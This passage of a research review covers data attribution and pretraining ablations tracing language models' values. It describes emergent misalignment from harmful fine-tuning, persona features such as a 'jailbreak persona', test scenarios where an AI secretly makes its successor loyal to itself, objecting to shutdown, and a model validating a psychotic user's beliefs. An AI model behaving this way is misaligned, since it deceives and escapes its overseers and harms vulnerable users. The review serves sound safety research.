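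These tests measure ability rather than values. Matlin and colleagues also ran the attribution on tests of moral judgement and social bias, but the results are hard to interpret. In one comparison, documentation about politics supported all twelve social and moral tests, with an average score of 3.5, but it scored 3.6 on the control tests, so it probably helps with multiple-choice questions in general. One tutorial with adult content ranked among the most influential documents for six tests, on subjects ranging from ambiguous pronouns to ethics.

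Ai2, the laboratory behind OLMo, cautions against reading the map as a recipe, such as adding literature to improve social reasoning.

### Villains on the web and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning data alone don't explain why the behaviour spreads so widely. One possible reason is that fine-tuning brings out a villainous character already present in the base model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the web documents from which a model may have learned such a character.

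The researchers began with four tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. They then asked each copy eight open-ended questions and had another model grade the answers. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers from the copies trained on harmful advice were misaligned but still coherent. The copies trained on good advice almost never gave such answers.

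Vetter and colleagues compared the two copies by running 44 prompts through both and using a sparse autoencoder to break their activations into features. Most of the features that differed had no obvious connection with harm. Among those with an obvious connection, training on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusals, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

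About 30 promising features per model were each added to the activations of a well-behaved copy, and about a fifth of them caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, nearly twice as many as the harmful advice had. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect.

Suppressing a feature in a misaligned model tests whether the misalignment depends on it. Suppressing one feature in Gemma 2 9B reduced misalignment to about 1 per cent, but suppressing the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it. The misalignment caused by harmful fine-tuning therefore does not always depend on a feature that can produce bad behaviour.

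Vetter and colleagues took one million web documents from Dolma 3, OLMo 3's corpus, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that cause misalignment. For several features, the top documents were about dark fictional characters, with many of these pages coming from fan sites, or about domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm activated on mocking and cynical writing about many subjects.

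These rankings, which don't use influence functions, show what a feature responds to. The model may have learned the feature from something else. A feature for villains should respond to any story about a villain, including one the model never saw in training. Nobody outside the companies that made the four models knows whether these documents were in the models' training data.

Vetter and colleagues then tested whether the documents could cause misalignment. For each of three features, they selected 1,000 suitable documents from the top 50,000 and had a language model write a user prompt that each document could be a reply to. In one version of the data, GPT-4o mini only cleaned up the human-written text. In another, it wrote a new question and answer inspired by the document. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on each kind of data at the same learning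 rate.

| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful advice | 17–28% | 25–35% |
| Human-written documents that activate the feature | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic questions and answers based on those documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic questions and answers based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Training on the human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. Afterwards, 73 per cent of Gemma 2's answers and 32 per cent of Gemma 3's made little sense. The synthetic pairs produced more misalignment with far less incoherence. They also worked across models, with Gemma 2 reaching 10.8 per cent misalignment after training at a lower learning rate on pairs based on Gemma 3's villain documents.

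Vetter and colleagues conclude that most of the effect of the synthetic pairs comes from the content of the documents, and the rest from their format and GPT-4o mini's writing style. The figures above support this for Gemma 3, where random documents produced 4.0 of the 10.4 per cent, but not for Gemma 2, where they produced 3.8 of the 6.3 per cent. More than half of the effect in Gemma 2 therefore didn't depend on the documents being about villains.

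One explanation they suggest is that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already knows to the role of the assistant. This fits the persona selection model. A cruel answer to a user's question is strong evidence about how the assistant behaves, while a web page about a villain is weak evidence, because all kinds of people write about villains. But the human-written documents also came with a user prompt, so the question-and-answer format can't be the whole explanation. Replacing the synthetic answers with human-written ones would help separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4o mini's style.

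The failure of the human-written text doesn't rule out that those documents played a role in pretraining. Fine-tuning a model on a thousand web pages in place of an assistant's replies is very different from pretraining it on those pages among trillions of tokens of other text. In a separate test, Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents did strengthen that feature in 21 of 23 cases. They did not have the computing power to add or remove the documents during pretraining.

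### How reliable the rankings are

To test an attribution method, researchers need to know which documents a model learned from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained on the full corpus gets a question right, the removed sentences must have helped it learn the answer. A good attribution method should rank those sentences among the most influential.

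They scored each sentence by its influence on the correct version of a test sentence (such as "The boy hurt himself") minus its influence on an incorrect version ("The boy hurt herself"). The table gives the best result from three methods (K-FAC, TrackStar and a comparison of gradients alone) on their largest models.

| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten that came from the removed sentences |
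| --- | --- |
| "There are few", but not "there are all" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts | 35% |

A simple search for matching words found the right sentences for "himself" and "herself" every time. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while comparing gradients alone was generally the weakest method.

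These percentages may understate how well the method works, because many of the other top sentences were loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, two-thirds of the top sentences for the models trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Some of these were fragments, probably because the scoring method gives extra weight to very short texts.

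Values are likely to be harder to trace than grammar or facts. Sindlinger and colleagues chose things that a model plausibly learns from particular sentences, yet removing the sentences that support a fact lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points. A preference for honesty could come from millions of documents, most of which never mention honesty. The study used only one training run per condition, and its models are tiny by current standards.

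Another way to judge the methods is to see whether they agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods rely on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's measure of similarity in meaning, or overlap in wording. Methods of the same type often agreed, but agreement between types was low. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity in meaning. A shortlist based on similarity, like the one Bao and colleagues use, may therefore leave out many of the documents that a gradient method would rank highest.

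Even among gradient methods, adding the curvature changed the ranking so much that the average correlation between the rankings with and without it was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth point out that the scores from one gradient method could still predict which of two documents another would rank higher. But their test fits the relationship separately for each query, so it would count a completely reversed ranking as perfectly predictable. High predictability with negligible average correlation suggests that the methods agree on some queries and give roughly opposite rankings on others.

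This comparison used fine-tuning data and measured agreement rather than accuracy, so one of the methods could still be right. But a researcher who tries several methods and reports only the one that finds the most convincing documents could support almost any account of where a value came from.

### Testing a ranking by retraining

A top-ranked document is only a possible source of a value, partly because a document can rank highly just for being on the right subject. When Dolly generated the false claim that fortune cookies originated in China, the article that Bao and colleagues found to be most influential says they are not a Chinese tradition. A document arguing against a value could rank highly for the same reason.

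Influence functions also estimate the effect of one document at a time. Suppose a corpus contains a hundred stories about machines that resist being shut down, and any one of them is enough to teach the model to object to shutdown. Removing a single story changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, even though removing all hundred would change the model's answer.

A researcher can test the ranking by training three models: one on the full corpus, one without the top-ranked documents, and one without the same number of random documents on the same topics. If the value weakens only in the second model, the ranking identified documents that contribute to it. Dai and colleagues, whose work Sindlinger and colleagues describe, ran a similar test on 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, even though sentences containing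 the pattern itself stayed in the corpus.

Unlearning the documents takes less compute than retraining without them, but it can damage abilities that the model also learned from many other documents, and the resulting model is not the same as one that was never trained on the removed documents. Researchers should repeat whichever test they use with several random seeds, because removing a few documents may have only a small effect that could be mistaken for random variation between runs.

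## Tracing a change in values to the fine-tuning data

OLMo 3's preference dataset is tiny compared with its pretraining corpus, so a researcher can score every pair of answers in it, train again without the highest-scoring pairs and see whether the behaviour goes away. Scoring can also take much less compute than influence functions do, because a trait direction, extracted as described earlier, can replace most of the calculation.

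### Scoring examples with a trait direction

Suppose v is the direction for a trait in the model about to be fine-tuned. For a training example, let a(y) be the model's average activation over the dataset's answer y, and a(y′) its average activation over the answer y′ that it would have written itself. Then

projection difference = v · (a(y) − a(y′)),

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A positive score means that the dataset's answer lies further along the direction than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait. For a preference pair, the same formula compares the preferred answer with the rejected one. A still cheaper score, the vector filter, is just v · a(y).

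Two invented examples, with v = (0.6, 0.8), show what the vector filter can miss.

| Example | Activation for the dataset's answer | Activation for the model's own answer | Projection difference | Vector filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| B | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 | 4.2 |

The vector filter ranks B first, although the model already answers that way and has little to learn from it.

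Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive both scores from influence functions. Ordinary influence functions start from one particular answer, and the top-ranked examples often just share words with it. Kowal and colleagues replace the answer with the activation along v on a test prompt:

concept influence = −(gradient of v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g,

where H is again the curvature and g the gradient of the loss on the training example. Two simplifications make this cheap. One ignores the curvature. The other assumes that a training step moves the activation on the test prompt in exactly the direction that would reduce the loss on the training example. What remains is

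−v · (gradient of the loss with respect to the activation).

Moving the activation towards the activation for the dataset's answer should reduce the loss, so this is roughly the projection difference. Leaving the model's own answer out of that difference gives the vector filter.

The second assumption is more doubtful, because training on an incorrect sum may barely change the model's activations on a question about revenge. But the difference in computing time is large. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and concept influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to estimate the curvature.

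### A small part of the data can do more than the whole

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment: harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and maths solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on each dataset, ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" trait, removed examples from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and fine-tuned again. A language model scored the results for evil from 0 to 100.

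Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the evil score in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make the model considerably more evil than training on the full dataset did. For insecure code, the score was about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with only the selected examples.

The harmless half of the data dilutes the effect of the rest, and a good ranking removes it, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. A random sample of the harmful half might also have produced a more evil model than the full dataset. But Kowal and colleagues report that some harmful examples have a stronger effect than others, so the ranking probably does more than separate the two halves. Either way, a dataset with little overall effect can contain examples that would have a large effect if a model were trained on them alone.

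Concept influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The two low-compute scores outperformed ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which would be expected if the second assumption does not hold when the training and test prompts have little in common.

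The vector filter did better on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning it on only the 5 per cent that the filter ranked safest gave the same ability score but an evil score of 0.8. All three evil scores are near the bottom of a 100-point scale, so the gain in safety is small.

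### How OLMo 3's values changed

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which trait to look for and had chosen data that would cause it. Sun, Conmy and Engels studied the ordinary training of OLMo 3 7B Instruct in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They measured how the model's values changed from stage to stage and tested whether they could have predicted the changes from the data.

Their test has 43,960 queries, each of which sets two values from a list of 265 against each other. For each query, Claude Opus 4 wrote reference answers ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. A judge model uses these to rate OLMo's answer on both values, and the value with the higher rating wins. Sun and colleagues then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which converts the results of these contests into one score per value. It uses the formula given earlier for reward models, with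 values in place of answers, so a value that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73 per cent of the contests between them.

A single ranking of values describes some models better than others. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* fitted such a ranking to each of several models and used it to predict contests left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4 per cent for o4-mini, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

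OLMo's ranking changed most during the Instruct model's SFT and during DPO. It changed less during the earlier SFT on written-out reasoning, and very little during reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect because its rewards came only from answers that a program can check. This can't be the full explanation, because Ettinger and colleagues report that OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also used about 50,000 chat prompts for which another language model scored the answers.

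SFT, which included safety examples, raised values such as age-appropriateness in the ranking, and DPO lowered the safety-related values again. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced part of OLMo's greater compliance with harmful requests to preference pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that DPO changes a model's stance when the two answers clearly differ in values.

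### One habit behind many values

For some of the 265 values, the reference answers that most favour the value are refusals. A model can support intellectual property rights, for example, by declining a request. Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable reference answers that are refusals. They compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

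Such a ranking may therefore largely reflect how readily a model refuses. During DPO, OLMo changed mostly by becoming less likely to refuse. Readiness to refuse could count as one value, but reporting this shift as a change in dozens of values would count it dozens of times.

To remove this effect, Sun and colleagues generated a second test with less dangerous queries and no refusals among the reference answers. The changes in OLMo's values still correlated with the refusal scores from the original test, though less strongly. Refusal therefore seems to be part of a broader cautiousness that also affects how the model answers when it doesn't refuse.

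### Why finding the top example doesn't explain a behaviour

After DPO, OLMo validated the beliefs of a user who showed signs of psychosis. Sun and colleagues ranked the preference pairs by their influence on this behaviour. The top pair favoured complying over refusing, and the bottom pair favoured refusing. The researchers argue that identifying the top pair isn't enough to explain the behaviour, because any behaviour has a most influential example, and finding it doesn't show why the opposing examples failed to prevent the behaviour.

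Suppose 60 pairs push a model towards compliance and 40 push it equally hard towards refusal. The model learns to comply, and the top-ranked pair favours compliance. If the numbers were reversed, the model would learn to refuse, but the same pair could still rank highest for compliance. To explain what the model learned, the researcher needs to add up the effects of all the pairs in the dataset.

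Even the total would not show why OLMo complied. It may have done so because this user's message resembled the prompts in some of the compliant pairs, or because it had learned a general rule to be helpful and not refuse. These explanations predict different behaviour on other prompts. A developer who only wants to remove the behaviour may not need to know which is right, since removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining can still work.

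### Predicting a change from the whole dataset

Sun and colleagues tried to predict changes in a model's values from the fine-tuning data alone. They calculated how far each example pointed along each value's direction, averaged this over the dataset, and ranked the values by the average. For OLMo's DPO stage, this ranking had a correlation of 0.741 with the ranking of the actual changes.

The method compares values with one another because a single average means little on its own. The value directions share a large component, so a dataset could align with nearly all of them without strengthening every value.

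The 0.741 is less impressive because values that share a tendency to refuse rise and fall together, so predicting whether refusals will become more or less common is enough to get most of the ranking right. That prediction is still useful, because the refusal scores alone don't show the direction of the change.

Measuring a random 1 per cent of a dataset gave similar predictions. The change in values therefore probably came from examples throughout the data, rather than from a few that a developer could delete.

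Sun and colleagues also tried predicting the effects of SFT with a text embedding, which represents the meaning of a text without using OLMo's activations. The embedding worked better than activations, but it failed on a dataset of buggy code. The coding prompts looked harmless, yet training on them lowered some safety-related values. Activations predicted that drop moderately well.

The prediction also failed for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The preferred answers there are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that OLMo would become safer, but it became less safe. Sun and colleagues point out that even the preferred answers were much less safe than OLMo's own. In a hypothetical case where the rejected answer scores 2 out of 10 for safety, the preferred answer 4 and OLMo's own answer 9, the preferred answer is 2 points safer than the rejected one, but imitating it would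 lower OLMo's score by 5.

The state of the model before training matters in another way. Sun and colleagues trained the SFT model on a smaller set of DPO pairs, then repeated the run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The swapped run changed the model's values more, pushing the model towards refusal as SFT had already done. The two answers in each pair differed by the same amount in both runs, so the size of that difference alone doesn't determine how much a model changes.

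In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on a wider range of values. They trained four base models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families on 49 values, one at a time, using SFT or DPO, and measured the effect on 66 values. They score an increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. For example, if training on honesty raises a model's support for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8, and the maximum is 1, the score is 0.5.

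They then checked whether training on one value has more effect on values with similar representations. The best method compared the model's activations on examples of each value, and its similarity scores correlated at 0.45 with the measured effects, excluding each value's effect on itself. The similarity of the values' names and definitions correlated at only 0.05, so it is almost no help in predicting whether training on one value will change another. The 0.45 isn't directly comparable with the 0.741 for OLMo, because it comes from predictions that used generic examples of each value instead of the actual training data.

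### Setting the mixture of opinions in advance

Researchers don't need attribution if they decide what the data contain. Liu and colleagues, a different team whose work on party leanings came up earlier, controlled the data using survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree. They compared Democrats with Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each to build eleven training sets. Across these sets, the share of answers that follow the first group, p, rises from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

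Three base models were trained with SFT alone, with SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and with SFT followed by both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used balanced data, so any imbalance came from the last stage.

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, here eight, and each is compared with the average:

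advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. This experiment rewards the first group's answer with probability p and the second group's otherwise. If six of the eight answers get a reward of 1 and two get 0, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the six have an advantage of 0.58 and the two have an advantage of −1.73. If all eight answers are identical, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

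Suppose the model gives the first group's majority answer on n₁ questions and the second group's on n₂. Then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5.

When 60 per cent of the SFT examples followed the Democrats, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement of 0.72, so the amplification was 12 percentage points.

The table gives the average amplification in points across the three models and three pairs of groups. The last column comes from the experiment on undoing a party leaning, described earlier. It gives the number of differently leaning versions of each model, out of eleven, that no mixture in the final stage could bring back to an even score.

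| Sequence | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on other questions | Versions that stayed uneven, out of 11 (Llama, Qwen, OLMo) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 | 0, 0, 0 (after a second SFT) |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 | At most 2 each |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 | At most 2 each |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 | 4, 5, 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 | 3, 7, 0 |

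On the covered questions, every sequence of training stages exaggerated the data's imbalance on average, and those ending in GRPO did so least. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves a model so confident that its eight answers are often the same, which would give a later GRPO stage little to learn from. On the other questions, the models shifted in the same direction as the data, but their lean was usually weaker than the data's. Mixing in five times as many general knowledge questions did not stop SFT from exaggerating the imbalance.

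### How much of the amplification is real

Part of the amplification comes from counting only each model's most likely answer. Suppose 15 of the 25 rewordings of a question have the Democratic answer and 10 have the Republican one. A model that learns these proportions perfectly gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60 per cent, but the agreement score counts the model's answer as Democratic, ignoring the 40 per cent probability of the Republican one.

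Liu and colleagues addressed this by repeating the analysis with full answer distributions. The amplification shrank, most of all after SFT, but did not disappear. However, the new score has a similar problem. It measures how much closer the model is to one group than to the other, divided by the distance between the groups, which is small on many questions. If 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans say yes, a model that says yes with a probability of 60 per cent is 5 points from the Democrats and 15 from the Republicans. The difference equals the whole distance between the groups, so the model gets the maximum score of 1, although its answers are split only 60–40.

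The models' confidence is better evidence that DPO does something more. Confidence here runs from 0 (equal odds) to 1 (certainty). After SFT on balanced data, the models scored below 0.25, as they should if they had learned the mixture. After SFT and DPO on balanced data, they scored about 0.7, so DPO had made them take firm sides on individual questions even though the data favoured neither group.

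Treating these leanings as values is also a problem. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept the numbering, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed too. The models had apparently learned which option numbers to choose more than which opinions to choose. This could explain some of the shift on questions outside the training data. On 67 per cent of the religion questions used for training, for example, the evangelical majority's answer has the higher number, so a habit of choosing high numbers would look like an evangelical leaning.

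There are also two reasons to be cautious about the results on undoing a leaning. SFT used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, which may partly explain why it could undo every leaning. In the three-stage sequences, both earlier stages trained the model on the original mixture, so the last stage had to undo two rounds of training instead of one. This could make combinations of DPO and GRPO look worse at undoing a leaning than they are.

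### What remains open about pretraining

The mixture experiments can't show how far the fine-tuning data had to move the models' opinions, because Liu and colleagues had no usable measurement of those opinions before SFT. The base models chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set.

After SFT on the same mixtures, the agreement scores of base models and already tuned models differed by only 0.02 on average. They differed more after DPO or GRPO, especially when most of the data followed the Republicans. A model's existing leanings therefore seem to matter more in these later stages, but the developers' own post-training could have produced those leanings.

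Data filtering provides more direct evidence that some leanings don't come from the opinions in the fine-tuning data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to change OLMo's behaviour by removing examples from a shortened version of its SFT data. The only behaviour it reports changing this way is refusal. OLMo still leaned liberal and presented both sides of an issue when its SFT data contained only coding problems. Those tendencies may come from the base model's training, including the instruction data in its midtraining.

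Alternatively, the answers to the coding problems may have carried the leaning, since other language models wrote much of OLMo's SFT data. Small models can pick up leanings from another model's answers, as described earlier, but Liu and colleagues measured only a slight effect. Larger models trained towards opposite groups differed by 63 points in agreement on the covered questions, while the small models trained on their answers differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points. Such a weak effect probably couldn't account for a clear liberal lean.

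Pretraining may also determine which values change together. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues compared which values have similar directions in their OLMo and Qwen models and found an average correlation of 0.84 between the models' patterns. Learning from similar web text would explain this, but so would the assistant-style text that developers now include before post-training. Researchers have to change the pretraining corpus to find out whether the same fine-tuning data would have a different effect after different pretraining.

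## Pretraining again with different data

The most direct way to find out whether pretraining text gives a model a value is to pretrain two models that differ only in that text, give them the same post-training, and ask them the same questions. This kind of data ablation shows how a model behaves without certain documents, which attribution methods only estimate. Pretraining is expensive, so researchers have mostly used small models and changed only a small part of the corpus.

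### What to change and how much to train again

Removing documents from an ordinary corpus tests whether they helped cause a tendency that models already have, while adding documents tests whether text of that kind could cause it. A large effect from added text may therefore reveal little about ordinary models, which are trained on far less of it.

Removing or adding text also changes something else about pretraining. A researcher who removes a tenth of the corpus has to train on less text or repeat some of the rest. If the researcher adds text, training has to run longer or use less of the other text.

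In the main study of this kind, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs and cost roughly $35,000. Repeating only the midtraining stage, the last 50 billion tokens, would take about a tenth of the compute, and continuing from a finished base model for another billion tokens would take about one five-hundredth. These shorter runs can show that late text is enough to change a value, but they don't test the influence of earlier text.

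The best time to add text during pretraining may depend on how the researcher later generates text from the model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety data entered pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the data entered after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. With a generation method that steers towards safe completions, adding the data from the beginning worked best.

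Another way to save money is to pretrain on artificial data instead of natural language. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on data from an artificial world and varied the share of one kind of data from 32.5 to 100 per cent. As that share grew, emergent misalignment spread more widely relative to its effect on the task that caused it, and the ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. So the pretraining mixture can affect how a model generalizes from fine-tuning, at least in this toy setting.

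In an early experiment with natural text, reported in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. A classifier scored the training text for toxicity. One method dropped the worst documents. Another, conditional training, kept all the text but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, so that the researchers could later prompt for good text with the "good" marker. The average toxicity of the models' text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training.

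They also tested whether it was enough to introduce the markers late. On a measure of how much personal information the models leaked, models scored 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to teach good behaviour from the outset than to have a model unlearn bad behaviour. But the models that started late also saw fewer markers, so the differences could reflect the number of markers as well as their timing. Toxicity and leaked addresses are also only loosely related to values in the sense used here.

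### Four corpora with different text about AI

Grosse and colleagues' influence scores suggested that a model had learned from science fiction to object to being shut down, but they didn't retrain the model without the stories. Tice and colleagues ran a broader version of that test, asking whether models choose harmful actions partly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems choosing such actions.

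They compared four corpora. The first was ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to filter out text about AI. The blocklist excluded any document that contained certain terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating documents that had passed.

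Each of the other two corpora added synthetic documents to the ordinary one, and these made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. Six language models wrote them as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, stories and so on. In one corpus the AI in the documents takes the harmful (misaligned) action, and in the other it takes the acceptable (aligned) one. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

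The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and each of these has about 2,800 synthetic documents in each direction. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and these have no synthetic documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

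| Corpus | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The 31 per cent is more relevant than the 9 per cent to where the behaviour of ordinary models comes from, because filtering removed text that occurs naturally on the web. The rate of misaligned choices fell by 14 points, so existing text about AI seems to have contributed to the ordinary model's choices. The aligned documents show that a developer can change the choices much further with text written for the purpose.

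But the blocklist was crude. Tice and colleagues designed it to miss as little as possible, so it also caught many documents about science, software, biology and the military. One was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course but mentioned a "genocidal conflict" between humans and another intelligent species. Some of the 14 points could come from removing such text, or from repeating other documents to replace it. Removing an equal amount of text on similar subjects that didn't mention AI would have tested this.

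With two options, a model that guesses scores 50 per cent, so the figures of 45 and 51 per cent need care. The ordinary model also had the strongest preference of the four for one position in the list of options. Because the researchers averaged over both orders, such a habit pulls the score towards 50. Suppose a model always picks the first option on a fifth of the questions, whatever it contains, and otherwise behaves like the filtered model. Its score would be

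0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 31 = 35 per cent.

It would pick the first option about 60 per cent of the time, which is at the upper end of what most prompts produced. So the order of the options probably doesn't explain the ordinary model's 45 per cent, but guessing could still account for part of it.

Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout training had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. Adding such documents later had a much larger effect, as the next comparison shows.

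### The same models after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, using OLMo 3's data for SFT and DPO. They tested the resulting models with several system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message. "You are an AI assistant" is the closest match to the base models' prompts, which began with a statement that the model is an AI. A second prompt specified a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. All figures are for the article questions.

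| Corpus | Before post-training | After, with the matching prompt | After, with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The aligned documents lowered the rate with both prompts, but the matching prompt changes how much of the reduction we attribute to each stage. With it, the ordinary model's rate falls by only 3.7 points, so about two-thirds of the 11 points that post-training seemed to contribute came from the wording of the system prompt. If we count the documents first, they lower the rate by 35.5 points and post-training raises it by 3.2. If we count post-training first, it lowers the rate by 3.7 points and the documents lower it by another 28.6. Averaged over both orders,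 the documents account for about 32 points of the 32.3-point reduction and post-training for almost none. The interaction is 6.9 points, so post-training weakened the documents' effect by about a fifth.

Post-training may still be important for such behaviour in general. The safety examples in OLMo 3's data mostly concern users who ask for something harmful, whereas the test is about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Post-training aimed at the same scenarios as the test would probably have contributed more.

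The model trained on documents about misaligned AI gave the strangest result. Before post-training, adding the documents raised the rate by 6.1 points, making this model the worst of the four. After post-training, the documents lowered the rate by 14.2 points, to 26.8 per cent from the ordinary model's 41.0 per cent.

Tice and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a lot of text about a bad behaviour gives post-training a clearer target. This would resemble the finding that toxic pretraining text can make it easier to steer a model away from toxicity. However, the model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, when the proportion of misaligned documents in its training data had not changed. They have no explanation for that drop, and with one training run per corpus, it could be specific to this run.

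After post-training, the aligned documents lowered the rate by 28.6 points compared with the ordinary corpus, but documents with the opposite message also lowered it by 14.2 points. Up to half of the aligned documents' benefit might therefore come from training on any documents about these dilemmas, whichever action the AI in them takes.

The models that received the documents late don't support this explanation, however. The next table again uses the article questions and the matching prompt.

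| When the model read the documents | Aligned AI, before post-training | Aligned AI, after | Misaligned AI, before post-training | Misaligned AI, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throughout (5.5 billion tokens) | 9.2% | 12.4% | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| During midtraining only (0.5 billion) | 6.0% | 20.2% | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| After midtraining (0.5 billion) | 0.9% | 14.4% | 73.5% | 47.5% |

When the misaligned documents came late, the rate rose above the ordinary model's and stayed there after post-training, so the documents' message clearly mattered in those runs. Documents added after midtraining had the largest effect on the base model, but post-training reversed more of it. With aligned-AI documents, the final result was still almost as good as when they were included throughout training, which used about ten times as much synthetic text. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit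 without repeating pretraining.

Tice and colleagues also tested how the models respond to more fine-tuning. Training on another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left the rates roughly unchanged. But when they fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and no corpus consistently protected against this.

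### Whether the models learned a value or an answer

The synthetic documents describe the same situations as the article questions, so a model could do well on those questions by remembering which action the AI takes. The textbook questions control for this. The aligned documents lowered the rate on these questions too, from 40 to 6 per cent before post-training and from 39 to 10 per cent after it, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

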